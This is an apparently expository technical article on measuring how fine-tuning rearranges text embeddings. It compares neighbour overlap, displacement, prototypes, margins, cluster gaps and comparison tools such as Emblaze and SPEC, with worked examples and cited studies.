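**Cosine or straight-line distance.** For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between a and b is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so both measures give the same neighbours. For other vectors they can disagree. Cosine is undefined for "film", whose vector has length 0, but the other eight words can be compared both ways. By cosine, the two nearest neighbours of "director" change from "generous" and "nice" to "nice" and "good", so its overlap is 1/3, compared with 1 by straight-line distance. "Director" lies close to the origin, where a vector's direction has little to do with which words are nearby. The safest choice is the measure that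 the search system or classifier uses.

**Sets or ranked lists.** Overlap treats the first neighbour and the tenth alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes a score that also takes order into account:

rank similarity = Σ 2 / ((1 + |r − r′|)(r + r′)) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

The sum runs over the m neighbours that the two lists share, and r and r′ are a neighbour's ranks in the two lists. "Good" is the first neighbour of "nice" in both lists, which gives 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Among the neighbours of "good", "nice" rises from second place to first, which gives 2/(2 × 3) = 1/3.

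Rank similarity ignores neighbours that disappeared. If an item loses nine of its ten neighbours but keeps the closest one in first place, it still gets a perfect score of 1. The survey therefore also describes multiplying rank similarity by Jaccard overlap, which in this case gives 1 × 1/19 ≈ 0.05. In the nine-word example, the product separates the five words that had tied. "Nice" and "awful", which kept their closest neighbour, score 1/3, while "good", "bad" and "superb" score 1/9.

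"Superb" scores low because, after training, "generous" is slightly closer to it (1.345) than "good" is (1.360). If "generous" had moved by 1.53 instead of 1.5, "good" would still be the closest word to "superb", and the overlap for "superb" at k = 1 would be 1 instead of 0. Near-ties like this are one reason neighbours differ between training runs. It helps to check how far a lost neighbour fell beyond the cut-off before interpreting the loss.

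**Items on many neighbour lists.** Before training, "good" was one of the two nearest neighbours of all five other judgement words. Afterwards it was a neighbour of only "nice" and "superb". The six judgement words lost seven neighbours between them, and three of those losses were "good". A single common neighbour can thus lower many scores at once. If it stays on many lists in both spaces, it raises many scores instead, without showing that anything else stayed the same. Comparing the real score with scores from shuffled pairings doesn't remove this effect, because shuffling also pairs the common neighbour with some other item's vector. A simple check is to count how many lists each item is on, then recompute the mean without the most frequent items.

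Two copies of a text remain neighbours however the model is trained. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates for this reason, but most of the remaining matches in their largest sets were copies they had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

### Evidence from changes in word meaning

Linguists who study how words change between periods or groups of speakers have compared displacement with neighbour-based measures for years. They train separate word vectors on each collection of texts, so they have to rotate one space to fit the other before measuring displacement.

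Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, tested both kinds of measure on English, French and German texts from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They measured displacement as the cosine distance between a word's aligned vectors in successive decades. For the neighbour-based measure, they took every word among the target word's 25 nearest neighbours in either decade, listed the target word's cosine similarity to each of them in each decade, and computed the cosine distance between the two lists. Results were consistent for neighbourhood sizes from 10 to 50.

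In all six data sets, nouns changed relatively more by the neighbour-based measure than by displacement, while verbs tended to change more by displacement. Earlier research had linked changes in nouns to cultural events such as new technology, and changes in verbs to gradual processes within the language. Six well-known cases fitted this pattern. "Gay", "virus" and "cell", which acquired new meanings through social change and technology, changed more by the neighbour-based measure. "Actually", "must" and "promise", whose use shifted gradually, changed more by displacement. The comparison of nouns and verbs is stronger evidence than these six hand-picked words because it covered thousands of words.

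Their neighbour-based measure is less sensitive than overlap when all the cosines are high. In the invented example, the two nearest neighbours of "generous" by cosine are "nice" and "superb" before training, and "bad" and "awful" after. Its cosines with these four words, in that order, change from 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.88 to 0.66, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.95. The cosine between these two lists is 0.98, so the measure shows almost no change even though both nearest neighbours have been replaced. This is likely to happen in practice because the vectors of general models are often concentrated in a few directions.

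Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, used plain overlap instead, with 1,000 neighbours per word. They chose a large number because Wendlandt and colleagues had found longer lists to be more stable. In tweets by younger and older celebrities, the word whose neighbours differed most was "dem". Its neighbours included "dese" and "dey" in the younger group's tweets, and "democrats" and "primaries" in the older group's. The ten words ranked highest by displacement included several names, such as "leo", "cole" and "carter".

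To test stability, they retrained the word vectors on the same texts and checked how many words stayed at the top of each ranking. The ranking by overlap was more stable in every collection. The advantage became substantial at about 250 neighbours, so it may not hold at k = 10.

They also compared both rankings with human judgements of how much German words had changed. The table gives the rank correlations:

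| Kind of change | Words | Neighbour overlap | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between general and specialised texts | 21 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Between time periods | 19 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning on specialised texts is more like the case in the first row than the one in the second, but the samples are too small to show which measure is better. With 19 words, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.82.

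Gonen and colleagues also point out that alignment rotates the space to bring all words as close as possible to their old positions, including words that really changed, so it can hide part of their movement and make unchanged words seem to move. This problem is smaller for a fine-tuned model that needs little or no rotation. The findings on word meaning are a good reason to report both measures for a fine-tuned model, but a weaker reason to drop displacement.

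### Where the lost neighbours went

Overlap shows that a neighbour left the list, but it doesn't show how far it went. Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues (2019), in *embComp*, a tool for comparing embeddings visually, added a score called spread. It takes an item's k nearest neighbours in one space and finds the worst rank that any of them has in the other:

spread = maximum rank in the second space of the item's k neighbours in the first

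"Good" and "superb" both have an overlap of 1/3, but their spreads differ. "Superb" lost "nice" as a neighbour, but "nice" is still its third closest word. "Good" lost "bad", which is now its fifth closest word, behind "director". "Generous" has a spread of 7 because "nice" is now farther from it than "film" is. Spread therefore distinguishes a neighbour that fell just outside the cut-off from one that moved far away. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. Measuring it from the fine-tuned model back to the general one shows how far away the new neighbours used to be.

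The tool also shows distances, because an item's top-ranked neighbours can still be far away. Raw distances are hard to compare across two spaces, so Heimerl and colleagues set a separate radius for each space, equal to the average distance from an item to its k-th nearest neighbour, and count how many other items lie within that radius of each item. For k = 2, the radius in the nine-word example is 0.56 before training and 1.10 after. "Superb" has one word within the radius before training and none after, when it lies between the positive and negative words and even its new nearest neighbours are far away.

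Heimerl and colleagues tried the tool on 1,477 research papers about visualization, which they embedded once from the abstracts and once from the full texts. Only 29 papers had the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, compared with about one expected by chance, so the spaces were related but very different. The papers with the most overlap, which kept 18 to 20 of their 30 neighbours, were mostly about networks and graphs. "Sequential Document Visualization" kept none. Its neighbours were about high-dimensional data when the embedding came from the abstract, and about text analysis when it came from the full text. Heimerl and colleagues concluded that full texts captured more specific topics, which they could not have learned from overlap scores without reading the titles.

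Scores for single items can also miss changes in whole groups. If "film", "director" and "actor" had all moved ten units in the same direction, each would still have the other two as its nearest neighbours and an overlap of 1. Gonen and colleagues found that some words in real data moved together with most of their neighbours. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) note in *Emblaze* that methods for finding individual items that changed don't easily extend to clusters. Detecting a group's move requires measuring the distances between groups.

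## Measuring how classes are rearranged

After fine-tuning a classifier, we are usually most interested in the groups that the training labels define. Fine-tuning should have moved texts with the same label closer together and texts with different labels further apart. To check this, we need a centre for each class and a measure of how firmly each text belongs to its own class.

### Prototypes and margins

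The prototype of a class is the average vector of its items:

μ_c = (sum of the embeddings of all items with label c) / (number of those items)

An item's distance to its own prototype shows how typical it is of its class. Comparing this with its distance to the other prototypes gives the margin:

margin = distance to the nearest other prototype − distance to own prototype

An item with a negative margin is closer to another class than to its own. Zhu and colleagues use these measures with cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity).

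In the nine-word example, suppose "good", "nice", "generous" and "superb" have the label positive, and "bad" and "awful" have the label negative. Training moves the positive prototype from (2.93, 0.50) to (2.93, 0.88) and the negative one from (3.15, −0.30) to (3.15, −1.80). With straight-line distances, the six words change as follows:

| Word | Distance to own prototype, before | Margin, before | Distance to own prototype, after | Margin, after |
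|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 2.67 |
| nice | 0.13 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 2.68 |
| generous | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.54 | −0.17 |
| superb | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| bad | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.23 |
| awful | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 2.65 |

The average margin rises from 0.53 to 1.93, but "generous", which had the second-largest margin before training, now lies closer to the negative prototype.

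Each item also shifts its class's prototype towards itself, which matters in small classes. If "generous" were left out when computing the positive prototype, the prototype after training would be at (3.07, 1.37), and the word's margin would be −0.68. It's therefore better to compute the prototypes from one set of texts and the margins from another.

All four positive words ended up further from their prototype than before, so the positive class became looser even as the two prototypes moved from 0.83 to 2.68 apart. A ratio takes both changes into account. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use

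within-class variation / between-class variation = average of |x − μ_own|² / average of |μ_c − μ̄|²

where μ̄ is the average of the prototypes. In the example, the ratio falls from 0.78 to 0.45, so the classes did separate relative to their spread. Doubling the length of every vector would double all the margins but leave this ratio the same.

The ratio of separation to spread also determines how often texts fall on the wrong side. Suppose the texts of two classes scatter around their prototypes in a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. If the prototypes are a distance Δ apart, Zhu and colleagues show that the share of texts closer to the wrong prototype is

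Φ(−Δ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2σ, 16% of texts are on the wrong side, and with Δ = 4σ only 2% are. Halving the spread therefore helps as much as doubling the distance between the prototypes.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 can reverse the measured effect of fine-tuning on class separation. *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild* (2026) studies a model that finds different recordings of the same song, so each song is a class. The paper divides the average distance between recordings of different songs by the average distance between recordings of the same song. On one test set, fine-tuning raised this ratio from 2.78 to 3.23 for the unscaled vectors but lowered it from 3.43 to 3.21 for the scaled ones. Search results on that test set also got worse. The scaled ratio was the relevant one because the best-performing version of the system used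 scaled vectors.

### Why training texts look too good

Prototypes also suit classifiers for a theoretical reason. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) describes neural collapse, which happens when a network continues training long after it classifies every training example correctly. The vectors of each class shrink to a single point, the prototypes move as far apart as they can, and the classification layer comes to pick the class with the nearest prototype.

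Hui and colleagues found that image networks often collapse on their training images but not on test images. In some of their experiments, networks that had collapsed more also had features that were less useful for a new task. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points to evidence that collapse occurs even when the training labels are random. Tight, well-separated classes of training texts may therefore show only that the model has memorised the labels, which is another reason to measure separation on new texts.

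Ordinary fine-tuning usually stops well before this point. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked within-class variation while BERT trained on online comments and on sentence pairs, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of steps.

### Classes with more than one cluster

A prototype describes a class poorly if the class consists of several separate clusters. Negative reviews might form one group about acting and another about ticket prices, with their average in an empty region between the two. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, developed a method that lets a class have as many clusters as it needs:

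1. Treat every text as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measuring the distance between their averages.
3. Merge them, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster would overlap that of a cluster with a different label.
4. Continue with the next closest pair until no more merges are possible.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it's the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Two hulls don't overlap if some vector w and number b satisfy

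w · x + b ≥ 1 for every x in one cluster, and w · x + b ≤ −1 for every x in the other

Among all the solutions, the one with the shortest w also gives the size of the gap between the clusters, 2/|w|.

If the method ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. If it ends with more clusters than labels, at least one boundary has to bend.

Zhou and Srikumar applied this method in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, using five sizes of BERT. One task was to recognise which of 50 types a question belongs to. They measured accuracy by training a small neural network on the embeddings, with the encoder frozen, and testing it on 500 new questions:

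| Numbers per vector | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 399 | 51 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| 256 | 127 | 52 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| 512 (4 layers) | 113 | 51 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| 512 (8 layers) | 110 | 52 | 80.7 | 89.8 |
| 768 | 162 | 51 | 85.2 | 90.4 |

Fine-tuning gathered each type of question into nearly a single cluster in all five models. The smallest model improved most, by about 80 questions out of 500.

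But the number of clusters is a poor guide to accuracy. Fine-tuning the smallest BERT to label parts of speech cut the number of clusters from 3,936 to 20 but raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.7%. Among the general models tested on question types, the largest had more clusters than the three mid-sized ones but was the most accurate. A large drop in the number of clusters is unsurprising, because the clusters come from the training texts, which fine-tuning fits directly.

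The cluster count is also not very informative when there are few texts relative to the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate two groups totaling up to 769 texts, even if the labels are random. One task, on the roles of prepositions, had only about 90 training examples per label, so it's unsurprising that the largest model had one cluster per label on it even before fine-tuning.

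### How far the labels move apart

Fine-tuning can change the gaps between clusters even when every label already has its own cluster. In *DirectProbe*, fine-tuning BERT to recognise how two nouns are related increased the smallest gap between any two labels from 0.42 to 4.73. For parts of speech, the smallest gap rose from 0.30 to 0.77.

A classifier is more likely to confuse two classes when the gap between them is small. Zhou and Srikumar grouped the 45 pairs of noun relations by the size of their gap in the general model. The 20 pairs with small gaps accounted for 93% of a classifier's confusions, the 20 with medium gaps for 7%, and the five with large gaps for none. In each of the other four tasks, pairs with small gaps accounted for about 97% or more of the confusions. In three of those tasks, most pairs had small gaps, so most confusions would have involved them even if gap size made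 no difference. The result is more convincing for the functions of prepositions, where only 42% of the pairs had small gaps.

A gap can grow just because all the vectors got longer. In the later study, the labels moved in different directions and by different amounts, so overall scaling doesn't explain the whole change. But Zhou and Srikumar didn't study the structure within clusters, so their gaps don't show how large the separation is relative to each label's spread.

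Labels not used in training can also move closer together. After BERT was fine-tuned on parts of speech, with all prepositions under one label, the gap between each of 40 finer preposition categories and its nearest neighbour shrank.

Measuring the gaps between clusters can miss a problem, as the six judgement words show. DirectProbe finds two clusters both before and after training, and the gap between them grows from 0.30 (between "good" and "bad") to 1.12 (between "generous" and "bad"). These results don't reveal that "generous" now lies closer to the negative prototype, because the method only requires that a flat boundary separate the clusters, and one can still separate "generous" from the two negative words.

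To see whether labels kept their relative positions, Zhou and Srikumar listed the distances between all pairs of labels before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two lists. For the 17 parts of speech, each list has 136 distances. In BERT's upper layers, the correlation stayed above 0.5 for all four tasks where they could compute it. They conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement and changes even the higher layers only "slightly". That seems overstated, since a correlation of 0.5 means that the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones. Still, labels that were far apart in the general model tended to stay far apart.

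They used the same correlation to compare the training texts with the test texts in each model. It fell after fine-tuning wherever they could compare the two. These are the results for the four-layer model with 512 numbers per vector:

| Task | Training–test similarity before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.96 | 0.72 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.93 | 0.78 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
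| Prepositions, role | 0.84 | 0.54 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Prepositions, function | 0.82 | 0.44 | 86.3 | 85.1 |

Accuracy fell in only one of Zhou and Srikumar's 25 combinations of model and task, shown in the last row. That combination also has the lowest similarity after training, so they suggest that keeping the training and test texts from diverging might prevent such losses.

The evidence that this divergence hurts accuracy is thin, and much weaker than the evidence for the divergence itself. The test set had 457 prepositions, so the drop in accuracy amounts to about five of them, and a different fine-tuning seed might have reversed it. The largest BERT also had a similarity of only 0.52 on preposition roles after training, yet its accuracy on that task rose from 74.5% to 81.1%.

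### Symptoms and Reddit communities

Gaps and margins show whether classes are separate, but a model could separate them perfectly without placing related classes near each other. Checking the arrangement requires outside information about which classes should be close. The Qwen3 study by Zhu and colleagues used such information for 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health.

Two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology and one in computational linguistics, independently judged which of 14 symptoms, such as sleep disturbance, excessive worry or withdrawal from other people, are characteristic of each community. They used community rules and diagnostic criteria, and agreed on 94% of the judgments. A third person settled the rest. The expected distance between two communities is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of their symptoms. The anxiety community has five symptoms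 and the ADHD community has four of the same five, so their distance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Addiction and alcoholism have identical symptoms and a distance of 0.

For each model, they computed a prototype for each community and used RSA to correlate the cosine distances between prototypes with the expected distances, using ranks instead of the raw values. Fine-tuning used only the names of the communities as labels and never the symptoms. The two models have 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters:

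| Communities | 0.6B, general | 0.6B, fine-tuned | 4B, general | 4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 about mental health | 0.541 | 0.712 | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| All 28 | 0.703 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.789 |
| All 28, controlling for the mental-health split | 0.567 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.682 |

Among the mental-health communities, agreement with the symptom table rose by 0.17 in the smaller model and 0.14 in the larger one. Across all 28 communities, agreement started higher but rose by only about 0.05.

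The scores for all 28 communities are high partly because of how the researchers built the table. The 11 communities that aren't about mental health, such as those for jokes and personal finance, have no symptoms in it. They therefore all have the same profile, and their expected distance from every mental-health community is 1. Of the 378 pairs of communities, 242 include at least one of these 11, so nearly two thirds of the expected distances don't measure how similar two sets of symptoms are.

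A second table records only whether two communities belong to the same category, mental-health or other, and has a correlation of 0.71 with the symptom table. A model that could only tell mental-health posts from others would therefore score 0.71 over all 28 communities. The general 0.6B model scored 0.703. Making this distinction can't improve the score within the 17 mental-health communities, so Zhu and colleagues treat those results as the main ones.

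The last row of the table removes the effect of the divide with a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r_ME − r_MC × r_EC) / √( (1 − r_MC²)(1 − r_EC²) )

Here r_ME is the correlation between the model's distances and the expected ones, and r_MC and r_EC are the correlations of each with the control table C. If C explains all the agreement between the model and the experts, the numerator is zero.

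### Checks for topic and style

Two communities may be close because their members write about similar things or in a similar way, whatever their symptoms. Zhu and colleagues made four more control tables for such similarities. This table gives the results for the 0.6B model:

| Control | Correlation with the model, before | After | Agreement with symptoms under this control, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
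| Emotional tone | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Writing style, such as sentence length | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Words for emotions and social life | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Topics | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Tone and style explain little of the agreement with the symptom table, but topics explain much more. Controlling for topics lowers the fine-tuned model's score from 0.758 to 0.47. Fine-tuning still raises the score by 0.05 with this control, compared with 0.055 without it.

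The controls in this table were applied to the scores for all 28 communities, so some of what remains after each control may still reflect the divide between mental health and everything else. The larger gain among the 17 mental-health communities has no such control for topics. How much topic similarity to remove is also debatable, because people with similar symptoms write about similar things. The topic model used the embeddings, so the control for topics wasn't independent of the spaces under study.

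The 95% interval for the 17 communities is 0.40 to 0.66 for the general 0.6B model and 0.62 to 0.79 for the fine-tuned one. The slight overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both scores come from the same communities. The intervals account only for the choice of posts, and a different training seed or set of communities could also change the result.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the confusion left after fine-tuning occurs mainly between communities with similar symptoms. Their figures for this come from a simulation with six invented categories, so for real posts the claim remains a plausible interpretation of the topics they examined. They caution that joining a community isn't the same as having a diagnosis, and note that they tested one family of models on one data set.

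### Uniform regions where people disagree

The labels in the symptom study are certain because we know which community each post came from. In other tasks, people disagree about the labels. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) studied 10,753 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not by a majority vote of five annotators. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, on these labels and examined the embeddings of the test tweets.

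They used Mapper, a method that turns a cloud of points into a network. It gives each text a single number, such as its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. It then divides the range of these numbers into 40 overlapping intervals and clusters the texts in each interval by their full embeddings. It links two clusters if they share a text, which can happen because the intervals overlap. A set of linked clusters forms a region. A region can be long, curved or branching, so Mapper can represent classes that a prototype would describe badly.

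Rair and colleagues counted a region as uniform if more than 90% of it had the same label, first using the human labels and then the fine-tuned model's predictions. The table gives averages over six ways of assigning the initial number:

| Annotators who agreed | Model's accuracy | Regions uniform in human labels | Regions uniform in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 95.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% |
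| 4 of 5 | 82.2% | 54.8% | 98.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 61.5% | 31.5% | 98.0% |

For the most disputed tweets, all the tweets in a region had the same prediction in nearly every region, but they had the same human label in fewer than a third. The model was also often very confident about individual tweets. It rated one as not offensive with 97% confidence, although three of the five annotators found it offensive.

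Some of this uniformity is inevitable because the classification layer computes its prediction from the same embedding that Mapper uses. Texts with nearly identical embeddings therefore get the same prediction unless they lie right at the boundary between classes. The high figures mean that few regions straddle this boundary, but they don't show that the texts in a region are alike in any other way.

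The clustering step also discards texts that fit no cluster, which could remove many borderline cases. For two of the six ways of assigning the number, it discarded about 26% of the most disputed tweets. This can't fully explain the uniform regions, because for another way it discarded fewer than 4% and all the regions were still uniform. The human figures are also harder to interpret because a region can contain as few as two texts, and two randomly chosen disputed tweets have the same label about half the time.

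The result also depends on the model, and fine-tuning doesn't always produce near-perfect uniformity in predictions. With BERT-Base, only 59% of the regions of disputed tweets were uniform in predictions, even though its accuracy on them (60.7%) was almost the same as RoBERTa-Large's. For tweets on which all annotators agreed, BERT-Base's regions were about as uniform in predictions (68.6%) as in human labels (68.1%). The researchers still see the same overall pattern in all six models they tested, with the largest differences for disputed tweets.

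### Categories or only labels?

Clean separation after fine-tuning might mean that the model has learned what distinguishes the categories, or only how to predict their labels. For example, a model that represented offensiveness as people judge it should place many disputed tweets between the clear cases. Training on majority labels does little to encourage this, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label.

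Fine-tuning can also produce clear clusters by stretching a difference that was already there, as it did with "good" and "bad" in the nine-word example, so new clusters don't necessarily mean new knowledge. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, pairs of concepts clustered by relation only after fine-tuning, yet a simple classifier on top of the general model already identified the relation 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the fine-tuned model. This is possible because a classifier needs only a few informative directions, while distances depend on all of them.

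A fine-tuned embedding model could take a shortcut and sort the Reddit posts by obvious words, such as the names of conditions and drugs. Low, Rumker and colleagues (2020), who collected the posts, trained simple classifiers to recognise each mental-health community and listed the strongest cues in *Natural Language Processing Reveals Vulnerable Mental Health Support Groups*. The cues for the ADHD community included "adhd" and the names of two drugs, Adderall and Vyvanse. The list for the PTSD community began with "ptsd", "trauma" and "flashback". The names of other conditions were among the strongest signs that a post did not belong to a community.

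The agreement with the symptom table is better evidence of understanding than separation is, because the training labels contained no information about which communities have similar symptoms. But the names of conditions could account for part of this agreement. A general model has been trained on a lot of text about alcoholism and addiction, and may place the two words close together. If posts cluster around the names of conditions, their prototypes could match the symptom table without the model using what people write about their symptoms.

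One way to test this is to delete the names of conditions and drugs from new posts, encode the posts with both models, and recompute the margins and the agreement with the symptom table. If fine-tuning still improves the agreement, the names can't fully explain the improvement. A harder test is to leave one community out of the training and check whether its posts are embedded near those of communities with similar symptoms. The classification layer has no row for that community, so training can't have assigned it its own position.

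Even a model that passes both tests may have lost distinctions that its labels didn't cover. *MiqraBERT* (2026) describes a Hebrew model fine-tuned to recognise parallel verses in the Bible, such as 2 Samuel 22:2 and Psalm 18:3. After fine-tuning, the cosine similarities of parallel and unrelated pairs overlapped by only about 6%. But a two-dimensional map of the general model's embeddings had separated biblical Hebrew from another register of the language, and this separation disappeared after fine-tuning. Margins for parallel verses would have shown only the improvement on parallel verses. Prototypes for the two registers could have measured the loss, but only if someone already had register labels and thought to use them.

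## Finding changes nobody expected, and estimating what was missed

Prototypes and margins only measure classes that someone has labelled, and a change in a word's neighbours goes unnoticed unless someone looks them up. The embedding users whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed mostly looked up items they had chosen themselves. Some chose words they already knew had changed in meaning, and others chose items they expected to be hard for the model. Only one picked items at random. Several worried that they would never find anything unexpected by choosing items themselves.

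### Sorting every item by how much it changed

A program can check every item instead of a chosen few. The Embedding Comparator, which Boggust and colleagues built in response to the interviews, supports this procedure:

1. Score every item in the comparison set, for example by its neighbour overlap.
2. Sort the items by score.
3. Read both ends of the list.
4. For any item that looks odd, compare the neighbours it lost with those it gained.
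5. Search the training texts for the item to find a cause.

The items that changed least are worth reading because they may include some that should have changed. For instance, if "awful" kept all its old neighbours after fine-tuning on sentiment, something probably went wrong.

Boggust and colleagues tried the procedure with a machine learning researcher. The researcher started from fastText vectors and tuned them while training a network on 25,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The network classified 84.7% of new reviews correctly. The comparison set had 4,891 words, and these were among the notable changes:

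| Word | Before tuning | After tuning | Likely source in the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| bore | close to "carrying" and "containing" | close to "boring" and "dull" | complaints about boring films |
| redeeming | making up for faults | negative | "no redeeming qualities" |
| 7 | a number | close to positive adjectives | ratings out of ten |
| avoid | neutral | expresses a judgement | probably warnings to other viewers |
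| generous | – | more negative than before | "I'm being generous giving this movie 2 stars" |

"Europe", "vietnam" and "cinematographer" hardly changed, as expected, since they express no judgement. The change in "generous" surprised the researcher, who could explain it only by going back to the reviews.

The explanation is plausible, but a few striking phrases can't prove it. A word's total move depends on all the reviews that contain it, so the next step would be to count how many reviews with "generous" are negative. If only about half are, the sarcastic ones probably aren't the cause. A stronger test would be to remove the sarcastic reviews and retrain. If the explanation is right, "generous" should then stay closer to its old neighbours.

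### A test with 15 users

Boggust and colleagues tested whether the tool helps people find more. They asked 15 people with experience of embeddings to compare word vectors from books of 1800–1810 with vectors from books of 1990–2000. Each participant spent half the session with the tool and half in a programming notebook that included code for listing a word's neighbours and drawing maps. Seven started with the tool and eight with the notebook.

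| Average per participant | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories about causes | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Time to first insight (minutes) | 1:16 | 8:13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. When using the notebook, nine participants thought of words that might have changed and looked them up, much as the interviewees had done.

An insight was any remark that an item, or a type of item, was represented similarly or differently in a meaningful way. Nobody checked whether the insights were true, so a tool that displayed convincing noise could have scored well. The notebook had no sorted list. One participant tried to write a function for neighbour overlap, but it was too slow for more than 40 words. A plain sorted table might therefore have provided much of the tool's benefit without its graphics.

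The test didn't involve fine-tuning either. Participants could recognise many changes from general knowledge, such as "aids" moving from "help" to the disease. After fine-tuning, the explanation for a change is often in the training texts, and searching them takes longer than recalling a familiar fact.

### Groups that change together

A sorted list of single items can hide a pattern that many items share. Emblaze, the tool by Sivaraman and colleagues, looks for such patterns by grouping items that gained and lost the same neighbours. The distance between two items x and y is

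½ [ J(gained by x, gained by y) + J(lost by x, lost by y) ]

where J is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap. In the nine-word example with two neighbours each, "bad" and "awful" both lost "good" and gained "generous", so their distance is 0. "Good" and "nice" both gained "superb" but lost different words, so theirs is 0.5. The method would therefore group "bad" with "awful" first, and the neighbour they both gained is the word that moved the wrong way.

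If k is too small, the method can still miss a tight group that moves as a whole, such as the three topic words. In a tight group of g items, each item has g − 1 neighbours inside the group, so k must be at least g for its neighbour list to include any outside item. Emblaze uses 100 neighbours by default.

A language researcher used Emblaze to compare BERT with versions fine-tuned on a collection of common-sense facts. The tool suggested a group of 17 musical instruments. After fine-tuning, less common instruments such as "bagpipe" and "piccolo" had joined it. Colour words had lost neighbours like "blue umbrella" and "yellow ribbon", which share a word with them but aren't colours. This confirmed the researcher's suspicion that the general model relied too much on shared words. Only three experts tried the tool, each on their own data and without comparing it with another tool, so Sivaraman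 and colleagues don't treat these cases as a full evaluation.

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, search for groups without using neighbour lists. Their method, SPEC, makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of items in each model and subtracts one table from the other. Suppose the general model gives reviews of the same genre a cosine of 1 and all others 0, while the fine-tuned model does the same for reviews with the same sentiment. For four reviews, the fine-tuned table minus the general one is:

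| | Horror, positive | Horror, negative | Comedy, positive | Comedy, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror, positive | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horror, negative | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comedy, positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Comedy, negative | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

SPEC divides the table by the number of items and computes its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list with one number per review, and multiplying it by the table only scales it by a constant, the eigenvalue. Here (1, −1, 1, −1) has the highest eigenvalue, 0.5, and separates positive reviews from negative ones. The lowest eigenvalue, −0.5, belongs to (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates horror from comedy. The eigenvectors with the highest eigenvalues therefore show groupings that fine-tuning created, and those with the lowest show groupings that it removed. SPEC needs no labels, so it could have revealed a loss like that of the two Hebrew registers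 to someone who wasn't looking for it.

Jalali and colleagues checked SPEC on a difference they knew about. CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text, tends to classify a photograph by any words written on it. They put text labels on photographs and used SPEC to compare CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained only on images. The groups found for CLIP followed the written labels, while those for DINOv2 followed what was in the picture.

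SPEC is better at finding large groups than small ones. If a group makes up 1% of the comparison set, tightening can't give it an eigenvalue above about 0.01. A change in the average cosine can also dominate the result. In the sentence model of Mohr and colleagues, that average fell from 0.303 to 0.015, which alone would produce an eigenvalue of about −0.29, with an eigenvector that has nearly the same value for every text. Centring the vectors first should remove most of this effect.

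### What a two-dimensional map can show

Many people look for unexpected changes by drawing a map of each space and comparing the two by eye. For t-SNE maps, this can be very misleading. The method first converts the distances from each item i to the others into shares:

share of j = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all other items k, and σᵢ sets how many of them count as close. t-SNE then arranges points in the plane so that their closeness matches these shares as well as possible.

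The map depends only on the shares. If all squared distances grow by the same amount C, the numerator and every term in the sum shrink by the same factor, so the shares don't change. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to prove that the same map can come from strongly separated clusters or barely separated ones.

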